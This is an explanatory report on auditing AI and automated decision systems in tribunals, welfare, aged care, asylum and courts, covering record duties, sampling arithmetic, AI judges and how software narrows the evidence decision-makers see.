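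These figures do not show that 19 agencies broke the law, because an agency with authority to automate decisions may not be using it, and OAIC did not ask the agencies what they were doing. Its staff found outside evidence of automation at only two of the agencies that had not disclosed it. Among agencies that do automate decisions, the share that disclosed it could be anywhere from four in six to four in 23. An auditor with the power to demand an answer could establish which agencies automate decisions.

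The auditor should ask about every program, including those that nobody calls AI. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an agency in the review that said it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The agency's answer could still be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI.

Finding the program is often easier than getting the evidence needed to audit it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and identifies seven things that a system's developer or user tends to have and its challenger tends to lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Companies that resist disclosure often argue that the challenger hasn't shown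 a need for the evidence, or that it is a trade secret. The challenger is then stuck, because showing the need usually requires some of that evidence.

Courts declined to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where somebody contested access. A California court reasoned in 2015 that published descriptions and validation studies were enough without the source code. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

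The New Jersey defendant could also point to a program called FST, which uses the same general method. A court had earlier forced disclosure of its code, and an audit found that FST left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation. Later work showed that the program exaggerated the likelihood of guilt.

An institution can also deny that the software took part in the decision. Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook 3+, which displays applicants' information, including a risk score from another program, and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. In a 2024 case the government defended it as merely a user interface. A process auditor should still include it in the audit, because what officers see on one screen and which reasons are easiest to select can affect what they decide.

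Auditors don't always need the most sensitive material. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a challenger who can't see inside a model may learn as much by running it many times and reading its logs. To find out why the tribunal's search missed a letter, for example, the auditor needs the version in use that day, the search terms and a way to run the search again, but probably not the model's code. The FST case shows that this substitution does not always work, since a hidden design choice may affect only cases that nobody thinks to test.

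Auditors have a large advantage over people who sue because the institution can arrange access for them before it buys anything. Caputo recommends contracts that guarantee audit rights, access to data and the ability to move to another supplier. Where secrecy is justified, an auditor can inspect material in confidence, as experts do under a court's protective order. The contract should also require the vendor to keep old versions of its system available, because the version that handled an appeal in March may otherwise no longer exist when the auditor arrives in November.

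### What the record should contain

For each case, the tribunal should keep the file as it stood on the day, the search terms, the software version, the ranked results, and the summary exactly as the panel saw it. It should also keep drafts of the decision, a log of which pages each member opened, and a list of what the search left out.

The software should create these entries as it works. In Seck (2026), *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, each step of an automated decision writes an entry cryptographically linked to the previous one, so an auditor could detect later tampering. Seck argues that a trail assembled afterwards from prompts and outputs does not capture the reasoning. The test of the design used only 11 insurance appeals. Entries written during the work can still be wrong about reasons because, as Caputo warns, language models produce plausible explanations that may not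 reflect what drove the output. An auditor can trust a log of the pages the software retrieved more than the software's account of why they mattered.

Caputo's proposed Model and System Dossier would document an AI system rather than an individual case. US agencies would have to compile one whenever they adopt a new AI system that they will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier has nine main elements.

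| Element | What the agency documents | What it might cover at the tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, scope and decision role | The system's purpose, whether it advises or decides, and whether staff really use their discretion | The model searches, ranks and summarises, and the panel decides |
| Data provenance | The training data, the data it processes, and known gaps | Whether the search can read scans of handwritten letters |
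| Performance evaluation | Accuracy, consistency, error rates and speed, including for different groups | The share of relevant letters it finds, by type of illness |
| Stress testing and red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make it fail, and the reasons for using it despite any weakness that remains | Very long files, contradictory letters, text planted to mislead the model |
| Monitoring plan | How the agency will notice declining performance, and what level triggers a review | A monthly check against files that staff have read in full |
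| Explainability and traceability | What an outsider can reconstruct about a single case | A page reference for each sentence of the summary |
| Change log | Each retraining or change in data or processing, with reasons | The date the vendor replaced the underlying model |
| Governance and accountability | Who owns the system, approves changes and deals with problems | A named official |
| Procurement and vendor constraints | Audit rights, data access, portability and trade-secret limits | Whether an auditor may run an old version |

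The level of detail would depend on the stakes, so a system that sorts incoming mail would need far less documentation than one that recommends refusing benefits. If a vendor claims secrecy, the agency would have to explain what is missing and why. The Dossier would become part of the official record of a decision, so a claimant could challenge its gaps in court.

The entry on governance may become harder to complete as software agents from different organisations start to deal with each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

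The Dossier's main limitation for a process audit is that it describes a system in general. The tribunal could have an excellent Dossier even if its panels never opened the file.

### When the software changes

A Dossier goes out of date as the software changes, but an agency can't hold a public consultation over every small adjustment. Caputo therefore proposes a trigger for "material" changes, with four factors to guide the judgment:

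- Outcomes: approval rates move by more than a threshold that the agency set in advance.
- Reasoning: the system starts to rely on different factors, such as medical evidence instead of work history, even if approval rates stay the same.
- Populations: the change improves overall accuracy but makes results worse for a particular group.
- Architecture: the agency moves to a different kind of model instead of retraining the old one.

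After a material change, the agency would have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the effects it expects. Caputo argues that if new software changes the standard people have to meet, the agency has in effect amended its rule.

A small technical change can have large effects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that write notes of medical consultations. A second model checked for errors, and changing only its instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Three of Caputo's four factors concern effects, so the trigger would catch a change like this if somebody measured its effects.

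Two changes would make the trigger more useful to the tribunal. The tribunal's search tool doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so approval rates might barely move when the tool starts missing a certain kind of letter. The tribunal should instead run a fixed set of old files through each new version and compare the pages that each version retrieves. It should also compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed. If it used only the previous version for comparison, ten small changes could add up to a large one without crossing the threshold.

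### Legal duties to keep and disclose records in December 2026

Canada has the most direct rules for federal departments. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to assess a system's impact before using it and publish the result. The department must also document the system's decisions and tell people about the automation. Requirements are stricter for systems at the higher of four impact levels. For proprietary software, the department must keep the right to access and test the system, including every released version, in case an audit or court case requires it. The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until June 2026 to meet the new requirements.

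The European Union's AI Act sets detailed record duties for "high-risk" AI, but they do not apply yet. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The organisation using the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*), and the system's provider has a matching duty (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

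These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation (published on EUR-Lex) that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, migration and the administration of justice among the Annex III uses. A public authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply if its system is already in use on the relevant date and the design doesn't change significantly.

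Even then, the logs in a European version of the tribunal might be less useful than hoped. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Six months is also too short for an annual audit, since by December the tribunal could have deleted everything from before June. A system that only does preparatory work for a decision can fall outside the high-risk category, so a search or summary tool might be exempt altogether. Its provider would still have to document why it was exempt, and national authorities could ask for that document.

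The amended Act also lets equality bodies and other protectors of fundamental rights request documents from the national authority that supervises AI products, which must obtain them from the provider or user if necessary. This will be more useful once the delayed duties take effect, because providers and users will then have more documents to hand over.

In the United States, the main instrument is Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It does not bind the courts, but agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. For high-impact uses, they must also test the system beforehand, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and provide human oversight. The memorandum gave them a year to document these practices. A use counts as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. That definition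 could exclude a search tool for much the same reason that the European exemption could. Agencies placed only about one in eight of their inventoried uses in the high-impact category.

Australia relies on the general duty to publish in its Freedom of Information Act, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner considers to cover automated decision-making. The Act also protects people disadvantaged by an unpublished rule or practice if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known of the rule or practice. From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to explain when a computer program makes, or contributes substantially to, decisions that significantly affect people.

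Neither law sets out what an agency must record about an automated decision. The government consulted on a common framework between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and is still developing it. On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and review rights, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports. The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to an article republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026).

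Few institutions could run a process audit using only the records these laws require them to keep. The tribunal should set its own retention period, subject to privacy law, that is long enough to cover both the next audit and the time limit for a further appeal.

### Which cases to open

Sampling starts with a complete list of cases. If the tribunal's list omits withdrawn appeals, no sample from it can show whether a bad summary led people to withdraw. The auditor should draw the files at random after the decisions are final, so that staff can't take extra care over the chosen ones. If a committee makes only ten decisions a year, the auditor can read all of them instead of sampling.

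A random sample is the only part of the audit that gives an unbiased estimate of the overall fault rate. If 2 per cent of files contain a missed letter, a random sample of 100 files has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing the fault entirely.

An auditor who finds no faults in a sample can use the same arithmetic to work out the highest plausible fault rate, *p*. This is the rate at which a sample of *n* files would contain no faults only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large samples, *p* is close to 3 divided by *n*.

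| Files reviewed | Chance of finding no faults if the true rate is 2% | Upper limit on the rate if the review finds none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Finding no faults in 300 files therefore puts the rate below about 1 per cent, which for this tribunal still allows up to 100 affected appeals a year. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they overlook one in five, the limit rises to about 1.25 per cent.

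When the review does find faults, the estimated rate has a wide margin of error. Six missed letters in 300 files give an estimated rate of 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, or from 70 to 430 appeals a year.

**An enriched sample** takes extra files from places where faults seem likely, such as long files or poor scans. It finds more faults for the same effort, but it distorts the overall rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose 1,000 of the tribunal's files are high-risk and 8 per cent of them have a missed letter, while the rate in the other 9,000 is 1.33 per cent. An auditor who reads 150 from each group should expect about 12 faults in the first and two in the second, which looks like a rate of 4.7 per cent across the 300 files. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all the files gives the correct overall rate of 0.1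 × 8 + 0.9 × 1.33 = 2 per cent.

**A sample of agreements** covers cases where the person accepted what the machine proposed. Institutions tend to review disagreements because these are easy to notice, but Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that two assessors who agree may have made the same error.

Suppose the tribunal adds a program that recommends a result, and panels follow it in 9,500 cases and reject it in 500. If 10 per cent of the rejections and 3 per cent of the agreements are mistakes, then 50 rejections and 285 agreements are mistaken. A review of the rejections alone would miss 85 per cent of the errors, even though rejections have the higher error rate. Caputo adds that auditors can check how fast officials approve recommendations, since some approvals come too quickly for anyone to have read the case.

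Complaints are a poor substitute for any of these samples. They don't show how common a fault is, and they can mislead an auditor about whom it affects. Suppose 50 of the 200 appellants with a missed letter have lawyers, who read the file and make eight complaints, while the other 150 appellants make two. An auditor who read only those ten complaints would conclude that four-fifths of the affected appellants have lawyers, when only a quarter do. Complaints can still suggest faults to look for, and the auditor can add some of the files they concern to the enriched sample.

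Rare groups need separate samples. Suppose 3 per cent of appellants send medical evidence in another language, and the search misses a letter in 20 per cent of their files. A random sample of 300 files from all appellants would include about nine from this group, and there is a 13 per cent chance that the auditor would find no faults in those nine. The group's true fault rate could then still be as high as 28 per cent. The problem would also be hard to see in the overall fault rate, because the group adds only 0.6 percentage points to it. If the group has 300 files in total, an auditor who read 100 of them would probably find about 20 faults.

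Reviewers should receive all these files mixed together, without labels showing where each came from. If they know that a file came from the complaints desk, they already know that something went wrong. They need to see the decision to judge its reasons, so somebody else should remove only the record of what happened later, such as a successful further appeal. A hospital also has to include the files of similar patients who survived, because otherwise its mortality reviews can't be outcome-blind.

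Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

### When software does the reviewing

If each file takes three hours, one reviewer will need about six months to check 300 files. The tribunal might prefer to use a language model to check all 10,000. Hospitals have a similar reason to automate review, since one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million medical consultations a week. Developers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria.

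Abou Mrad and colleagues have drawn up a checklist of what a report on such a judge should contain. It is a proposal for clinical AI, but most of it would suit a tribunal. The main requirements are:

- the exact configuration, including the model version, instructions and criteria, and any criteria that the developers considered and dropped
- a comparison with several clinicians who apply the same criteria independently, without seeing the judge's scores, and whose original ratings the developers keep
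- results for each criterion, with counts of what the judge missed and pass marks that the developers set in advance
- separate results for random and high-risk samples, plus random checks of cases that the judge passed and cases where judge and clinician agreed
- the source of any labels used for training, and a plan for continued monitoring

The checklist asks for counts because a judge can have a high rate of agreement and still be useless. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example of 100 notes in which the judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 per cent of them. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. Most of the tribunal's files don't have the fault, so its figures would be closer to the second case. In one real evaluation of software for children's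 medicine, AI judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed between 89 and 100 per cent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Even if an automated judge refers doubtful cases to a person, people still have to read a random sample of the files it passed, because it can't refer a failure it doesn't detect.

AI judges are particularly weak at noticing omissions. Across eight designs, they were little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting added or changed facts. Telling them to check for completeness did not help much. They improved somewhat only when they compared every fact in the transcript with the note, one at a time. An AI judge reading the tribunal's summaries would therefore need to compare each fact in the whole file with the summary to have much chance of noticing that a letter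 had been left out.

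## How automated tools narrow the evidence before anyone decides

Evidence narrowing is a reduction in the range of relevant material that reaches decision-makers. Some narrowing is unavoidable because any summary leaves things out. It becomes a fault when the missing material could have affected the decision and the decision-makers don't know it is missing. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that human reviewers often appear only at the end of the process, after design choices have shaped what they see.

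The letter on page 212 of the appellant's file disappeared in a search, but it could have disappeared at several other points.

| Where evidence drops out | What the panel sees | What the panel doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages that match the query | A letter that describes the problem in other words |
| Ranking with a cut-off | The top 20 passages | The passage ranked 21st |
| Input limit | A summary of "the file" | The pages that the software never read |
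| Summary | A fluent page of text | The facts left out of it |
| Form | Completed boxes | Anything that had no box |
| Proxy | A figure for the person | The individual evidence that the figure replaced |
| Draft | One proposed decision | Other decisions that the file would support |
| Shared supplier | Two institutions that agree | The blind spot they have in common |

### Search and ranking

A keyword search returns passages that contain the chosen words. If an official types "mobility", the search won't return a letter saying that the patient "can walk only a few metres". It also can't return a scanned page that the software failed to convert into text.

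Newer tools search by meaning. The program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the query and returns the few passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This solves the problem of "mobility", but the cut-off can exclude relevant passages. If the tool always returns 20 passages, it may return all eight relevant passages from a short file, but it will omit at least 15 of the 35 in a seriously ill appellant's file. Returning every passage above a minimum closeness score would avoid that, but it could exclude an unusual document, such as a neighbour's note about carrying the appellant's shopping.

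Niu points out that a document can vanish in this way without anyone suppressing it. If officials at China's Tang dynasty court held back a report of famine until the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in the decision. This historical analogy doesn't show how often modern searches have the same effect.

People can badly misjudge how much a search has found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An evaluation of retrieval effectiveness for a full-text document-retrieval system*, studied lawyers searching about 40,000 documents to prepare the defense of a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found only about a fifth. Search has improved greatly since then, but a list of good results still doesn't show how many are missing.

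Committees that write medical guidelines depend on searches of research papers. A program can rank thousands of abstracts by predicted relevance, so that staff read from the top and stop when relevant papers become rare. If staff stop after finding 95 of 100 relevant papers, the committee may still have adequate evidence. But the five they miss will tend to be papers with unusual vocabulary, perhaps from another discipline, and could include the only study of a particular side effect.

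Sorting consultation responses by theme can hide unusual evidence. In 2025 the UK government tried a tool called Consult, which does this sorting, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. This is good evidence that Consult counts common opinions correctly, but weaker evidence about how it handles a single response from a nurse who describes a rare complication. The tool could file her response under "safety concerns" with several hundred others, and a minister who reads only the totals would not learn what she wrote. The same could happen when officials do the sorting.

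### Limits on what the software reads

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The largest models now accept well over a thousand pages, so the appellant's 300-page file would fit. An institution may still set a lower limit to save money, and some hospital records are longer than any model can accept.

The simplest way to handle a limit on length is truncation, where the software drops whatever doesn't fit. If it reads only the first 200 pages of a file, the summary will leave out a letter on page 212, yet it may look no different from a summary of the whole file.

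A more careful design splits the file into parts, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries, so a fact can be lost at either step. If each step keeps a particular fact 95 per cent of the time, the fact has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching the panel (0.95²). A diagnosis that appears on 40 pages will almost certainly reach the panel, but something that one doctor mentioned once is much more likely to be lost.

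Other tools search the file first and give the model only the results to summarize. If the search misses the most important letter, the summary will omit it, even if it accurately reflects what the model received.

### Summaries that leave facts out

The UK Home Office has trialled an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation doesn't give separate figures for the two faults, so the omission rate is unknown.

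Decision-makers with the tool took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The team logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, then checked the quality of a sample from each group. A similar share passed in both, and the reviewers attributed no failures to the tool.

This is reassuring about the summaries that people used, but it is little evidence about the other 9 per cent, which the specialists had already removed. Without that check, about one in eleven summaries passed on to users would be faulty if the rate stayed the same, but comparing every summary with its transcript would use up much of the time saved. None of the eleven users interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, though they couldn't have reported the effect of omissions they hadn't noticed.

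The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some users said this reduced the time saved. It also makes omissions harder to find, because readers can't see which pages the summary didn't use. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, only 42 per cent thought the summary gave the right amount of information.

The campaign group Open Rights Group criticises the tool on similar grounds in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), arguing that omissions may affect cases in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. EIN quotes a legal opinion that distinguishes organising a source from creating new text about it, and says that both this tool and the Home Office's policy search tool create new text. The distinction is useful to an auditor because a summary can replace the transcript, while an index leads the reader back to it. According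 to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it has used the tools in their cases, so they can't easily raise the problem.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured omissions more directly in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They judged that 1,712 transcript sentences, 3.45 per cent of the total, should have been reflected in the notes but were left out. They classed 286 of these omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. That is more than one major omission for every two notes, although the researchers were deliberately testing many versions of the software, including poor ones.

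Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared AI and doctors' summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Physicians who rated the summaries without knowing which were which found no significant difference in overall quality, even though the AI summaries were more concise, less comprehensive and contained more errors. Counting omissions, the AI summaries had 2.9 errors on average, against 1.8 in the doctors' summaries.

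Judges have begun to use automated summaries too. In September 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, disclosed in a ruling that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents for a procedural dispute he decided without a hearing. He treated the summaries as first drafts, checked that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. If he checked only that each sentence matched the documents, he could have found errors but would not have seen what the summaries left out.

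### Facts with no box on the form

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government has used since November 2025 to decide how much home care an older person receives, excludes some evidence by design. An assessor asks about the person's health and circumstances, in person or by phone, and enters the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and a second sets the person's priority. Assessors can also add free-text notes, but officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm doesn't use them, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding.

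The assessor therefore has information that the algorithm does not use, but has no power to act on it. Early guidance let assessors adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), but the government removed that power before the launch. The law now forbids them to change the funding level. An official said at the hearing that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. If an important fact fits only in a free-text box, the assessor can confirm every answer and still know that the result is wrong.

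The department insists that the tool is a rule-based algorithm and not AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The distinction doesn't affect a process audit, because a paper form with the same boxes and scoring table would exclude the same facts.

No one knows how often the tool gets the level wrong. By the time of the hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review and finished 181, of which 24 (13 per cent) led to a different decision. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review aren't a random sample, and a reviewer who has to apply the same rules would tend to confirm whatever the rules produce.

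In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 completed assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and the law. The Ombudsman wants assessors to be able to replace clinically inappropriate results with their own decisions. A Senate committee has also called for an override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

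### An average in place of payslips

Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, replaced individual evidence of earnings with a proxy, an average. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals, often for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided the year's earnings equally among its fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. The system then asked the person to explain any difference, and if they couldn't, the agency demanded money back.

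Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Her annual total of $26,000 is accurate but doesn't show when she earned the money, and the system spreads it evenly, crediting her with $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She then appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she received benefits, and the agency raises a debt against her.

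ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis by the social security researcher Peter Whiteford, who found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income.

The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the design made it hard for recipients to supply the missing evidence (overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the blog barnoldlaw, 2023). Letters went to old addresses, and the telephone number of the team responsible was deliberately left out. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Someone who went online and truthfully confirmed the annual total could receive a debt because the system then averaged that total. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through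 the online system (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging.

An auditor who looked only for software errors could have missed the main fault, because the software did the division correctly. It was more useful to ask what evidence the law required and whether anyone had it when the agency raised the debt. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government's senior lawyer advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

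Robodebt at least invited people to reply. According to IOI's *Automation*, the Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on another Australian system, which cancelled income support automatically without considering the job seeker's circumstances.

### Drafts that fix the options

A draft decision narrows the evidence by influencing which questions reviewers think are still open. If the tribunal's model drafts a refusal based on three medical reports, a panel member will probably consider whether the draft describes those reports fairly. The member is less likely to ask about a fourth report or imagine an equally good draft allowing the appeal. Rejecting the draft also takes more work than signing it, because the member has to go back to the file and write another.

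Niu compares this with Ming dynasty China, where secretaries drafted a reply to each document and attached it on a slip for the emperor. The emperor could write something else but usually approved the draft. Canada's Chinook tool, with its ready-made reasons for refusal, could work the same way.

In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI in preparing orders that the judges later withdrew. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather information from the case file for a draft. The cases came to light through a different fault from the narrowing of evidence. Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law in dispute. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before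 the usual checks.

Lawyers noticed these mistakes because the invented material was on the page. If the drafts had instead left out one side's best argument, only someone who compared the order with the whole file could have noticed. Known cases of AI misuse in courts will therefore understate how common omissions are.

### One tool in many institutions

When institutions use different methods, one can catch what another misses. Suppose the benefits agency's search misses a certain kind of letter in 200 of every 10,000 files, and the tribunal's separate search also misses it in 200. If the failures are independent, both searches miss the letter in about 4 files. If both bodies use the same tool to run the same search, both miss it in the same 200. The tribunal's agreement with the agency would then look like confirmation, even though neither had seen the letter.

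When an institution's staff all use the same search tool, they can all miss the same document. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), by November 2025 the Home Office had given every asylum decision-maker its policy search tool, which finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries. Users have to open the full policy document before relying on it, which protects them against a bad summary, but they can still miss a document that the search never showed them. Before the tool, two officials searching separately might have found different documents, and one of them might have noticed the difference.

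### Evidence from millions of papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), the largest study of whether AI narrows what people work on. They used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI in their research. They then represented each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and measured how spread out groups of papers were.

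Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, and received nearly five times as many citations, as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied across the field, and with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The researchers suggest that AI draws work towards areas that already have plenty of data.

The study gives reason to worry about narrowing, but it doesn't establish that a search tool narrows a tribunal's evidence. Most of the AI it covers analysed data and did not select what scientists read. The scientists also chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have already preferred popular topics.

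Researchers have long disagreed about whether easier searching narrows reading. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) found that as journals went online, researchers cited newer papers and concentrated on fewer of them. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2009) found that citations had become more widely spread. Ordinary databases might have had either effect, so an institution shouldn't assume it knows which effect its own tool has.

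### Comparison with the process it replaced

People working without software also miss evidence. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, ran a randomised trial in which people judged which abstracts were relevant to a medical review. One person missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies, and two people working together missed 3 per cent. A program that found 95 per cent would do better than one person but worse than two.

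Software can also widen a search. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted teams with lawyers and other reviewers who read every document. The software-assisted teams found 77 per cent of the relevant documents on average, and the manual reviewers found 59 per cent. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the best-performing software-assisted teams, so an average tool might not have done better than manual review.

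People sometimes leave evidence out on purpose. In the Robodebt case, officials rather than software narrowed the evidence that ministers and the Ombudsman received. The 2015 proposal to the Australian Cabinet did not mention averaging or government lawyers' concern that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first supplied only a newer opinion that supported averaging. They produced the earlier advice when the Ombudsman pressed for it, but gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman then concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being drafted and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

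Even so, Robodebt compares badly with the process it replaced. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week, according to barnoldlaw. The agency examined many more people and had much less evidence about each.

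The aged-care comparison is closer. Officials told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages were at the highest level, but in some places the figure reached 60 per cent. Some of that variation may reflect differences in need. If much of it came from the assessors, the old process let them consider more evidence but did not make them weigh it consistently. An override limited to cases with a recorded clinical reason could restore some of the missing evidence without all of the old discretion.

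For the tribunal, the result depends on what panel members do once they have the tool. Suppose that unaided members miss an important letter in 5 per cent of files because they are tired or skim. A search tool that misses it in 2 per cent is better, even if members rely on it completely. If they keep reading as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, both miss the letter in only 0.1 per cent of files. But if members used to miss it in only 1 per cent and now stop reading, the number of missed letters doubles.

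Two ways of reviewing files can also have the same error rate and still affect people differently. A tired panel member overlooks different things in different files, while a search that can't read handwriting may miss the evidence of every appellant whose doctor writes by hand.

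## Testing whether relevant evidence was left out

Following each page reference in a machine-written summary back to the file can reveal mistakes but not omissions, as with the tax judge's Copilot summaries. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, mentions a judge who complains that AI-drafted filings leave out binding rulings from the appeal court.

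An institution can estimate roughly how often a tool leaves out relevant evidence by redoing its work for a random sample, such as 100 summaries from the same version of the tool. Williams concludes that redoing the tool's work is the only way to find an omission, and that a judgment about one generated document doesn't carry over to others. Both points are fair for a single document, but a random sample supports an estimate for the rest. Checking the sample is easiest when the evidence has a known limit, as a 300-page file does. Nobody can read all case law or all medical research, so an auditor of those searches has to estimate what is missing.

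### A record of what the tool left out

Niu proposes that the software itself keep a record, called negative provenance, of what it excludes. For each important output, the software would produce three lists.

| List | What it contains | Example at the tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Passages that reached the language model | The benefits agency's assessment |
| Found but excluded | Passages that the search found and then dropped | A physiotherapist's note ranked 23rd when the cut-off was 20 |
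| Cut for length | Passages that the tool selected but had no room for | The last two pages of a hospital report |

The software would record a standard reason code for each document it excludes, such as duplicate, too old, too long or wrong jurisdiction. The record doesn't have to reproduce every excluded document, because the documents' dates, types and relevance scores are often enough to reveal a pattern. The software would also save the query, the thresholds and the version of the index, which is the searchable copy of the documents.

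In Niu's examples, the lists could show whether a legal research tool regularly drops precedents that go against the user's argument, and which data about a claimant a welfare system retrieved but then ignored or gave little weight. The auditor should read some of the documents behind each reason code, because the software assigns the codes and can get them wrong. For example, it might code a second letter from the same doctor as a duplicate when the letter reports that the patient has become worse.

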